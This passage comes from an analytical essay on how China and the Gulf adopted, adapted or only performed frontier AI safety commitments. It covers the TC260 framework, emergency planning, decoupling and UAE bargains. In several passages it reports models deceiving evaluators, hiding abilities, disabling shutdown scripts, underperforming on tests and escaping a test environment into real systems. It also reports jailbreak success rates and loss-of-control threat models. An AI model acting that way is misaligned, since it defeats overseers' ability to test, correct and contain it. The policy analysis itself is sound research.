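Much of the resemblance comes from the introduction to the Seoul text, where the signatories listed good practices, including red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave), public reporting of a model's abilities and limits, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to address global problems. The Chinese pledge contains close equivalents of all four. The shared wording is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese drafters accepted the eight numbered commitments, which are distinctive because they link a threshold to a duty to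 stop.

The additions suit Chinese conditions. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which they cannot recall after release, so a clause on open-source safety addresses a risk that matters more for DeepSeek than for OpenAI. Someone copying a foreign norm only for show would not need to add such a clause.

Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wanted AI to boost the economy and was anxious not to appear to be starting another crackdown like the one that hurt technology companies during the pandemic. The drafters may also have pruned the thresholds because companies would be the ones applying them. Chinese regulators already review public-facing models before release, and a company that set its own conditions for halting would be claiming some of the state's authority. If so, officials might accept similar thresholds set by the state.

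The pledge does poorly on the test of burdensome conduct. It dropped the only promise that could have required a company to abandon a finished model, and its promise to test before release largely repeated what regulators already demanded. The July 2025 update moved closer to the concerns addressed in Seoul, as companies promised to "strengthen the assessment of risks" from misuse in "frontier fields" (translation by Zhang and colleagues). This wording could cover biological weapons, for instance, but it does not commit companies to a threshold. The Shanghai framework included thresholds that same month, so the idea had not disappeared from China.

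### Loss of control in the state framework

Each new version of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework has given more prominence to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) prioritized innovation and placed loss of control last in its list of risks. The entry described an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. The first countermeasure for these ethical risks was to filter training data and verify outputs, which might reduce discrimination but would do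 little to stop a power-seeking AI.

The same document shows how far TC260 had adapted the idea of AI safety to Chinese concerns. The risks it lists include threats to "ideological security" and foreign restrictions on exports of chips, software and tools. A Western laboratory might instead regard export controls on chips as a safety measure.

Version 2.0, of September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. TC260 described how an AI might acquire resources and seek power after a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to an appendix that put human control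 first among the principles of trustworthy AI and called for people to keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It warned for the first time that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but proposed little to prevent this beyond better assessment of security flaws.

In version 3.0, of September 2026, TC260 treated loss of control partly as a present problem. It warned in the preface that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, with models optimising and improving themselves, that may exceed people's ability to predict and control it. TC260 also moved part of the problem from speculation about ethics to the engineering of models, by listing behaviour such as deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the risks inherent in models.

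A box in the document cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. The last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 may have been responding more to such events than to foreign norms. But much of the evidence reached it because Western developers and researchers had tested for this behaviour and published the results, so their testing influenced China even where the commitments did not.

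TC260 also committed to studying shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, and added an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It kept innovation as the "first priority" and continued to list export controls as a risk. It grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, area of use and scale of use. Western capability thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so a powerful model could cross one even if a company uses it only internally. Under the Chinese method, that limited use could count towards a lower grade.

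The framework is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Past versions led to more formal rules, and their order gives some idea of official priorities. TC260 drafted a plan for supporting standards within four months of version 1.0, and Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were among those that took effect by October 2025. Specific guidance on loss of control took longer. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times. These requirements are more demanding than anything version 1.0 said about loss of control, which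 counts against the view that the language on it is empty.

Sheehan and Singer also concluded that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 issued versions 1.0 and 2.0 in English as well as Chinese, which suggests that it wanted foreign readers. But it released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and Chinese agencies used the previous version to draft standards. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke infers the opposite from the English text of version 3.0, which she calls "clearly aimed for Western audiences" in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The framework's use in drafting Chinese standards is stronger evidence than a translation, which takes little effort and is compatible with either view.

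### Capability thresholds as emergency planning

China might accept thresholds more easily as part of a system it already has. Zhang and colleagues, a group based mainly at Chinese universities, propose adding them to the country's emergency management system, which covers earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. This is plausible because the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside such disasters.

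Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases. Under the proposal, each would include specific measures for frontier AI:

1. In prevention and preparedness, developers would define dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what safeguards each one requires.
2. In monitoring and early warning, they would test models regularly to see whether they were approaching these thresholds, much as seismologists watch for signs of an earthquake.
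3. In response and rescue, they would restrict access to a dangerous model and report to the authorities, while computing providers could cut off its hardware.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, they would investigate what went wrong, without assigning blame, and revise their policies.

A frontier safety framework contributes mainly to the first two phases, preparation and monitoring. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Writing that commitment is preparation, and testing the model for this ability every few months is monitoring.

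Zhang and colleagues would build this into the existing registration process for public AI services. A developer would have to file a safety framework that sets several thresholds beyond what its current model can do. Regulators would also add catastrophic risks to the tests a model must pass before release, perhaps using evaluations from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A draft standard from February 2024 provides some precedent, since it told developers to pay attention to the risk that models could self-replicate or help users with malware and biological or chemical weapons.

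The proposal would restore what the drafters of the December 2024 pledge left out. It would also change the norm by turning a promise that companies make and enforce themselves into a condition of registration. This would solve one problem with voluntary frameworks, which is that companies can weaken them when a rival pulls ahead. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it could create another if officials set rigid requirements or companies under-report their results. An emergency system also works best for dangers that people can recognise and measure in advance, but a model that conceals its abilities would be difficult to monitor.

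So far, this is a proposal by researchers. In September 2025, TC260 took a smaller step in the same direction by issuing guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI. The guidelines use the four phases, ten incident categories and four severity levels, but Zhang and colleagues still consider preparation for catastrophic risks during development inadequate.

### Rejecting a slowdown and promoting an alternative

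Beijing adapted some safety norms but rejected another. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require Chinese cooperation. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and supported export controls on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said Beijing saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause designed by American companies.

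TC260 released version 3.0, which includes a warning about self-improving AI, in the same week as this dispute. The researcher Gabriel Wagner argued that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Acharya's theory helps explain how they could share a concern but disagree so sharply about the remedy. Human control of AI was compatible with Beijing's existing aims, but a slowdown that preserved an American lead conflicted with its goals of economic development and technological self-reliance. Like the Thai proposal to ASEAN, Amodei's plan contained very little that potential supporters in China could adapt to local aims.

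A simpler explanation is that any country would refuse to stop while it was behind. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worried their American rivals. On this view, China's position in the race is enough to explain the refusal. Culture or local norms would be the better explanation if Chinese developers caught up and Beijing still refused an agreement on equal terms.

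Beijing has meanwhile promoted its own approach to international rules, arguing that no single country or company can produce effective solutions and that the United Nations should lead. It repeated this position in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology Risks* (2026). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and an agreement on it followed in July 2026. Two months later, TC260 described the organisation in version 3.0 as an authoritative and open platform for coordinating national strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

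Chinese officials present the framework as something other countries can use. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, called it a practical reference for global governance and stressed China's help for AI development in the global South. His comments appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网.

This resembles Acharya's final step, but it is not clear that China is promoting a version of the Seoul norm. A developing country that joins the World AI Cooperation Organization to gain expertise and access to technology may never have to consider capability thresholds. Acharya later introduced a separate term, norm subsidiarity, for rules that weaker states create to protect their autonomy from more powerful ones. That term may suit the organisation better, to the extent that its purpose is to prevent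 Washington from setting the rules. If the organisation also spread Chinese safety practices, such as TC260's measures against loss of control, that would count as localization.

### Convergence or political security?

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see China and the West converging on safety. Singer found a "surprising consensus" among leading Chinese and Western developers, and later versions of the state framework seem to support this view. Alex Colville disagreed in a direct reply published in 2025 by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language. He argued that "safety" in the Chinese pledge mainly means the political security of the regime. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a text about censorship can look in translation like one about catastrophic risk.

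Colville's best evidence is a set of standards for generative AI issued a few months after the pledge. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to the standards, which list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In sample questions connected with the standards, advocacy of human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power. A signatory that promises to red-team its models may therefore have such questions in mind, whereas Anthropic would be thinking of biological weapons or deception.

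He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised official policy. The test is small, but it shows that political controls affect what the models say. It doesn't show whether the companies test for catastrophic risks, which a developer could do while also applying political controls.

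The political reading explains why companies could sign the pledge so easily and why Chinese standards put content first. It explains the material on weapons and loss of control less well, since a government interested only in censorship would have little reason to worry about models that hide their abilities from evaluators or resist shutdown. Colville was also writing before TC260 greatly expanded this material in versions 2.0 and 3.0.

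The convergence reading explains that expansion and the wording shared with the Seoul text, but not why the pledge's drafters removed the thresholds or why the first parts of the framework to become standards concerned content labelling. Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer concede much of this, writing that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules and that they expect it to remain the priority.

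They also suggest a link between the two concerns when they describe the party's fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A party that wants to control information has its own reasons to dislike machines that ignore instructions. Chinese proponents of AI safety could attach a foreign concern about loss of control to this existing aim without persuading anyone to give the aim up. If so, Chinese officials could sincerely want to prevent an AI from escaping control while requiring the same AI to deny that Taiwan has democratized.

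## Strategic mimicry and the gap between policy and practice

The companies that signed the Chinese version of the Seoul text may never have acted on it, however carefully Chinese drafters rewrote it. One explanation would be strategic mimicry, or copying a norm for show. Critics often accuse a company of this after showing only that it copied something or wanted to look good, neither of which implies bad faith.

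### Copying from uncertainty, for status and in bad faith

Organisations often copy one another because they do not know what works. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this mimetic isomorphism in a 1983 paper on why organisations in the same field grow alike. One of their examples was Japan, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study France's courts, army and police and Britain's navy and postal system. Japan intended to use what it copied. Similarly, a young AI company that has never tested a model for biological risk might borrow OpenAI's thresholds because OpenAI has worked on the problem for longer.

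Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, found a similar habit among diplomats. His 2008 book on China's part in international security institutions, *Social States*, uses the word "mimicking" for newcomers who pick up an institution's language and routines because that is the safest way to behave somewhere unfamiliar. He distinguished this from social influence, in which a government conforms to win praise and avoid being shamed. In a 2001 article, he had distinguished social influence from persuasion on the grounds that a government can conform without agreeing with the norm. Such a government may still keep its word scrupulously, since an audience that catches it cheating will withdraw the praise.

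Some governments join human rights treaties in bad faith, with no plan to comply. The political scientist Beth Simmons called them strategic ratifiers in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Some of them want brief diplomatic credit, while others join because their neighbours have and they would stand out if they did not. They expect that violations will be hard to prove, or that the consequences will come after they have left office.

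Strategic mimicry combines the motive Johnston described with the intention Simmons described. A company that signs a pledge for the sake of its reputation and then honours it is not a strategic mimic.

Suppose three developers publish identical frameworks, one copying others out of uncertainty, one seeking status, and one engaging in strategic mimicry. Nobody could tell the three apart by reading the frameworks, but they would respond differently if a regulator announced that it would put every developer's test records online. The first would carry on, and might be glad to learn from the others' records. The second would test more carefully. The strategic mimic would look for a way out of the pledge, or for tests that any model could pass.

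### Two forms of decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt structures that outsiders expect and then shield their daily work from them. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms:

- In policy–practice decoupling, the organisation does not carry out its policy. A developer promises to test every model for hacking ability, for example, but skips the test when a launch is running late.
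- In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy without serving the policy's purpose. The developer runs the test every time, but the test is so easy to pass that it would miss a dangerous model.

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as laws and auditors made it harder to ignore a policy outright. An inspector can usually see whether a test took place but may not be able to judge its quality.

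Neither form proves strategic mimicry. A small company may sign in good faith and then find that it lacks the staff to comply, or that no reliable test exists yet. Stronger evidence would be that the company could easily have complied, knew that it had not, and hid the fact.

### China and the nuclear test ban

In his book on China, Johnston tries to separate motives that produce similar behaviour. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, its diplomats had little experience of arms control. They learned to write working papers and follow the procedures, and Beijing trained specialists to keep up with the work. Johnston treats this as mimicking, but it had a lasting effect because China now had officials whose careers depended on its participation.

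The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 required much more of China. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China about 45, so a ban would leave China's weapons designers with far less test data than their American counterparts. China kept testing during the negotiations from 1994 to 1996. It asked for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and objected to letting countries use their own intelligence to request inspections of one another. It dropped the exemption demand in June 1996, and accepted the inspections after negotiators raised the number of votes needed to approve one. China announced its last test in July and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

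Johnston concluded, largely by elimination, that social influence best explained why China signed the treaty. The treaty did not obviously serve China's military interests, and he found no threat or payment large enough to account for the signature. Chinese officials told him they worried about China's image if it stayed outside a treaty that the other nuclear powers and most developing countries supported. Many of them still thought the treaty was a poor bargain, which counts against persuasion as the explanation.

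A sceptic could argue that China gave up less than it seemed to by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China finished a series of tests just before it signed, and may by then have had the warhead designs it most needed. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named countries had ratified it, and one of them, India, had already refused to sign. China and the United States both signed without ratifying. China's behaviour is therefore largely consistent with wanting credit for joining a treaty that might never bind it.

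The sceptic's account explains the timing well, but it explains what followed less well. China has announced no test since 1996, although more tests would presumably have benefited its weapons programme. In 2020 the US State Department questioned whether activity at China's test site was consistent with a complete ban, and Beijing rejected the suggestion. Even if China did conduct some very small tests in secret, it gave up the large ones.

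*Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, agrees that the treaty put China's weapons programme at a disadvantage and that Washington used neither threats nor payments. But it attributes China's signature to rhetorical entrapment, in which other governments held Beijing to commitments it had already made in public. China had called for complete nuclear disarmament for decades, and in 1995 it had joined the other nuclear powers in promising a test ban by 1996.

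The two explanations have different implications for AI. If Johnston is right, a Chinese developer will keep a burdensome promise while an audience it values is watching. If entrapment mattered most, someone must be ready to remind the developer of its promise. Either way, China seems to have kept a promise that many of its officials disliked, so a commitment made for status is not necessarily empty. But a developer that skips a safety test may leave no trace, whereas seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent.

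### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, conducted the review that Thorbecke cited. It covered 857 model releases from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the releases, only nine of which had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other thirteen had some disclosure, but no test result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

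The December 2024 pledge called for both testing and openness. The count is strong evidence that Chinese developers have disclosed little, but weak evidence about whether they tested their models. It also overstates how often they broke the pledge. The review starts in 2021, almost four years before the pledge, and an average of 95 releases per company suggests that many were minor versions or different sizes of the same model. A fairer count would include only major models released since December 2024.

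The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of evidence. Seven outside experts scored them on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and two of the areas. "Current harms" covers models' safety benchmark results, privacy, past incidents and military use.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
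|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Z.ai and DeepSeek both had a D in the previous edition, from winter 2025. Alibaba's grade has not changed since then. The latest grades predate the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026.

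Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than on safety frameworks, and they also did better than Meta or xAI on current harms. Companies that wrote impressive policies but neglected their models would probably do better on frameworks than on harms. The comparison is rough, because the experts could weigh benchmarks, incidents and military contracts as they saw fit, but it suggests that the two companies' products are safer than one would expect from their published policies.

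The institute is an advocacy group and openly intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. More importantly, it relies mainly on public documents, so it cannot always tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation, but that cannot show what a company does in private.

### Zhipu's missing framework

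Zhipu, now Z.ai, is an example of policy–practice decoupling. It made the clearest promise of any Chinese developer when it signed at Seoul, but sixteen months after the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published one "yet".

Zhipu's failure to publish the framework it promised is less clearly strategic mimicry. A company acting in bad faith would do better to make a promise whose breach is hard to detect, such as a vague undertaking to assess risks, whereas anyone can check online whether a framework exists. Zhipu may have meant to publish one but given it a low priority, or it may have expected nobody important to object.

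Zhipu also had less to gain from Western goodwill after the US government put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, a month before companies were due to present their safety frameworks at the Paris summit. The summit itself paid more attention to investment than to catastrophic risk. If Zhipu signed the commitments for status, it had good reason to lose interest in them. This explanation fits Johnston's concept of social influence, and it accounts for Zhipu's behavior at least as well as a plan to deceive does.

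The company's other survey answers describe a fair amount of safety work. Zhipu reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, working on problems such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours and had tested this in the past year. It also said it had held a live emergency drill and had round-the-clock contacts in government. It reported having an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but said the field was too uncertain for it to publish one. The institute could not verify these answers, but Zhipu's admission that it had not published a framework is some reason to believe them.

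Strategic mimicry has a more general problem explaining the Chinese record. If companies wanted credit for safety without the burden, we would expect them to publish impressive safety policies, since writing one takes far less work than testing a model properly. Instead, most Chinese developers signed a short pledge and then published almost nothing. This was a poor way to impress Western readers, but signing may have been enough if the intended audience was the industry ministry, whose think tank announced the pledge.

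### Testing out of public view

Public silence would matter less if Chinese developers or regulators were testing models in private, and some evidence suggests they are. Regulators review models before release, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced the pledge, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024.

In 2025 CAICT tested fifteen open-weight coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, non-experts got a model to write working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real damage without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced methods to get round their safeguards.

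CAICT probably would not have published such results about leading Chinese companies if it cared only about appearances. But it withheld most of the names, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. For instance, it reported that attackers could triple the rate of harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model", but did not identify the model. Customers choosing between Alibaba and Zhipu therefore learn very little, and journalists cannot ask either company why it released a high-risk model. The companies can still learn from the results if CAICT tells them which ones are theirs.

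The tests are also better evidence about CAICT than about the developers, because the models were open-weight and CAICT could have tested all fifteen without the developers' help. CAICT's regular evaluations do depend on companies' cooperation. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. This gives companies a reason to enter the models they expect to do well.

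Means–ends decoupling may be a larger problem than missing tests. CAICT's report says that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI noticed that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The report ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a further benchmark in July 2026, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

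A Chinese developer could therefore pass every domestic test without knowing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. This counts as decoupling only if the tests are meant to serve the purpose set out in the Seoul text. A regulator who mainly wanted lawful and accurate output would see no gap between policy and practice, because the tests would serve the regulator's purpose.

### The Western record

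Western developers also have gaps between policy and practice. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that usually reports a model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page that tracks the conduct of AI laboratories, lists both cases. Google published a model card some weeks later, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a report.

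The survey reveals smaller gaps. Google DeepMind told the institute it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and had not mentioned this in the model card. Zhipu said it had released the version it tested. OpenAI described its framework as still being implemented, although it had published the first version in 2023. A threshold that does not affect a company's decisions is decoupled from practice, however well the company measures it, and the institute's experts objected that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers.

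SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its count cannot show how far they lag behind others. The institute's grades do show a gap, but it does not cleanly separate Chinese companies from Western ones. Mistral, a French company, broke the same promise as Zhipu while France was hosting the summit that marked the deadline. It was also graded below all three Chinese developers.

The leading American laboratories publish much more than Chinese ones, so critics can more easily find their failures by comparing a detailed policy with a detailed report. Counting broken promises would therefore favor the companies that made the fewest. DeepSeek, for example, could not have departed from a framework in early 2026 because it did not have one.

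### How an empty promise can come to bind

A promise made in bad faith can still change behaviour if other people take it seriously. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set out this argument in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), and called it the spiral model. It has five phases:

1. A government represses its people, who are too weak to resist or to get word out.
2. Activists publicise the abuses abroad, and the government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it.
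3. As pressure grows, the government makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners or signing a treaty.
4. Domestic groups use the concessions to organise and to demand more. The government accepts the norm in law, and argues only about whether it has violated it.
5. Under continued pressure from home and abroad, officials come to follow the norm as a matter of routine.

Strategic mimicry belongs in the third phase. The government makes commitments that it considers merely verbal, but they protect its critics, who can now say that they are only asking it to obey its own rules. Officials who answer these critics in detail find it harder to go back to denying that the rules apply.

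Something similar happened to Google in August 2025, when sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. If Google had not made those commitments, the parliamentarians could have accused it only of being secretive.

Statistical evidence suggests that such pressure is essential. In a 2005 study of government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that governments that ratified more human rights treaties did not treat their people better as a result, and sometimes treated them worse. But conditions tended to improve in countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. They called this the paradox of empty promises. Governments could use the treaties as cover, but the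 wider movement behind the treaties also helped activists hold them to account.

In a second study, published in 2007, they found that the treaties made no difference in the most repressive countries, even many years after ratification. Neither democratic reform nor civil society explained how those governments behaved. These findings seriously challenge the expectation that the spiral model works everywhere.

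The political scientist Christopher Fariss objected in 2014 that monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter in judging them, so countries could appear to be getting worse when they were not. After he corrected for this, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with less abuse. The same bias could make AI developers that test their models thoroughly and publish the results look worse than others, because they supply most of the evidence against themselves.

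### Who could hold these companies to their word?

China has few of the independent groups that the spiral model requires. Foreign non-profits need official approval to operate there, and domestic ones work under state supervision. Concordia AI follows AI safety closely, but it depends on good relations with the companies and officials it would have to criticise. Employees are not well placed to speak out either. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba or DeepSeek. Members of China's legislature also seem very unlikely to sign a campaign group's letter about Zhipu's missing safety framework.

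Chinese experts do press for stronger rules, but they usually address the state. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The seven experts who graded companies for the institute included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. So a Chinese scientist can help criticise Chinese companies publicly, at least through a foreign organisation that also criticises American ones.

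In China, regulators may do some of what campaigners do elsewhere to hold companies to their promises. The AI Industry Alliance's earlier pledges fed into binding rules, so a company that signs an empty promise today may be contributing to a future law, which would bind companies without any public campaign. But officials would choose which promises to enforce and, judging by the record so far, would start with those about content. They could also overlook a breach by a company whose success they valued.

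Foreign testers can apply some pressure too, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested whether attackers could hijack Zhipu's GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security. Outsiders can therefore measure what a Chinese company has not reported, which is harder with a closed American model. But a rival government is a poor messenger, because Beijing can dismiss its findings as part of the contest over technology.

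In the Gulf, the evidence is thinner and pressure groups are weaker. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the Future of Life Institute covered a developer from the region. The United Arab Emirates permits no political parties and tightly restricts independent associations, and its main AI developers have close ties to the ruling family or belong to Abu Dhabi's government. Pressure from Emirati campaigners is unlikely to explain why G42 met the Seoul deadline and the Technology Innovation Institute missed it. G42 depends much more on American partners, who can refuse to supply it.

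## Adoption in return for technology or market access, with the Gulf as the main case

American chip makers and the officials who license their exports have leverage over Gulf developers that no campaign group has. A developer that adopts a safety norm to stay on good terms with them is responding to inducement.

An induced adopter, like a strategic mimic, need not believe in the norm. But while a mimic performs for people who are unlikely to check, an induced adopter deals with someone who controls something it needs and can find out whether it is complying. If a supplier's engineers regularly inspect a developer's data centre, for example, the developer has to install the locks its policy describes. It may need only the written policy if the inspections stop but the chips keep arriving.

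Political scientists worked out much of the theory by studying countries that wanted to join the European Union. In a 2004 article, Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier argued that a government will adopt EU rules if the reward outweighs the political damage at home, the conditions are clear, and it believes the EU would otherwise withhold the reward. Sedelmeier found in 2008 that the new eastern members were complying with EU law at least as well as the older ones even after joining, though the European Commission could still take them to court. Hungary's government later went back on much of what the country had accepted in areas where the Commission's powers were weaker, such as the independence of judges.

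An induced norm should therefore last as long as the benefit continues and the other side can detect a breach. It may last even after both conditions end if domestic groups gain an interest in keeping it, such as regulators whose jobs consist of enforcing it.

### The UAE's nuclear bargain

The United Arab Emirates accepted an unusually strict bargain of this kind over nuclear power. Its officials expected demand for electricity to grow by 9 per cent a year and wanted nuclear reactors to help meet it. Uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel can produce material for bombs as well as reactors, so the United States wanted countries new to nuclear power to do without them. Under an agreement that took effect on 17 December 2009, the UAE agreed to do neither on its territory and gained access to American nuclear technology.

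Blanchard and Kerr (2009), in *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, a study for the US Congress, describe how Washington could check the promise and punish a breach:

- The UAE had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to nuclear sites and information, before the United States would license any exports.
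- If the UAE enriched or reprocessed, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied.
- The ban would outlast the agreement for as long as any of the supplied items remained in the UAE.

No earlier American nuclear agreement had barred the partner country from enrichment and reprocessing or made exports conditional on the Additional Protocol being in force. In October 2009, the UAE also passed a law that prohibited enrichment and reprocessing and created a nuclear regulator. The regulator's first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at its American counterpart.

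The UAE has kept its promise. The protocol came into force in December 2010, and the country has since built four reactors at Barakah, which run on imported fuel and produce about a quarter of its electricity. A Korean company built them, but the design included American technology, so Washington's permission still mattered. In 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran allowed Tehran to continue enriching uranium, the American congressman Ed Royce said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound. But the UAE, which by then had reactors under construction and a regulator to supervise them, did not start enriching.

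Officials on both sides called the pledge the UAE's own choice. In a 2009 statement archived by the Acronym Institute, the US administration described it as voluntary and principled. According to the UAE Embassy's *The United Arab Emirates and the United States Sign Bilateral Agreement*, the agreement reflected commitments the country had already made. The UAE had renounced enrichment in a policy statement of 20 April 2008. But it signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with Washington the next day, so its officials probably knew what the US wanted the statement to say.

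Another clause lets the UAE request talks on amending its agreement if Washington ever gives another Middle Eastern country better terms, which also points to a bargain. A government that had renounced enrichment purely out of conviction would have little reason to care what its neighbours were allowed to do. The UAE also had no enrichment plant to give up, and no nuclear material under international safeguards. The agreement is therefore good evidence that an inducement can sustain a promise not to start an activity, but weaker evidence that it can persuade a government to end an existing one.

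Saudi Arabia made a similar preliminary pledge in 2008, as the Arms Control Association reported, but unlike the UAE, it did not then sign a binding agreement. In 2019 its energy minister said the kingdom wanted to enrich uranium. Only the UAE's pledge had brought it anything in return that it could lose.

The UAE did less well on export controls, where American officials worried about sensitive goods passing through Dubai to Iran. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed stricter licensing for countries that posed this risk, and many observers thought the UAE was the target. The UAE passed a stronger export control law that August. Blanchard and Kerr found that two years later it had still not issued regulations to implement the law or fully staffed a body to enforce it, although Emirati officials pointed to joint operations that had intercepted shipments. Some members of Congress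 wanted to make nuclear cooperation conditional on better enforcement, but the agreement took effect without this. The threat of stricter licensing was enough to produce a law, but no particular benefit depended on enforcing it.

### G42 changes suppliers

G42's dealings with Washington began with a similar worry, this time about advanced chips and China. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. It then changed sides within a few months:

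- December 2023: Peng Xiao, its chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.
- February 2024: its investment fund said it had sold its holdings in China.
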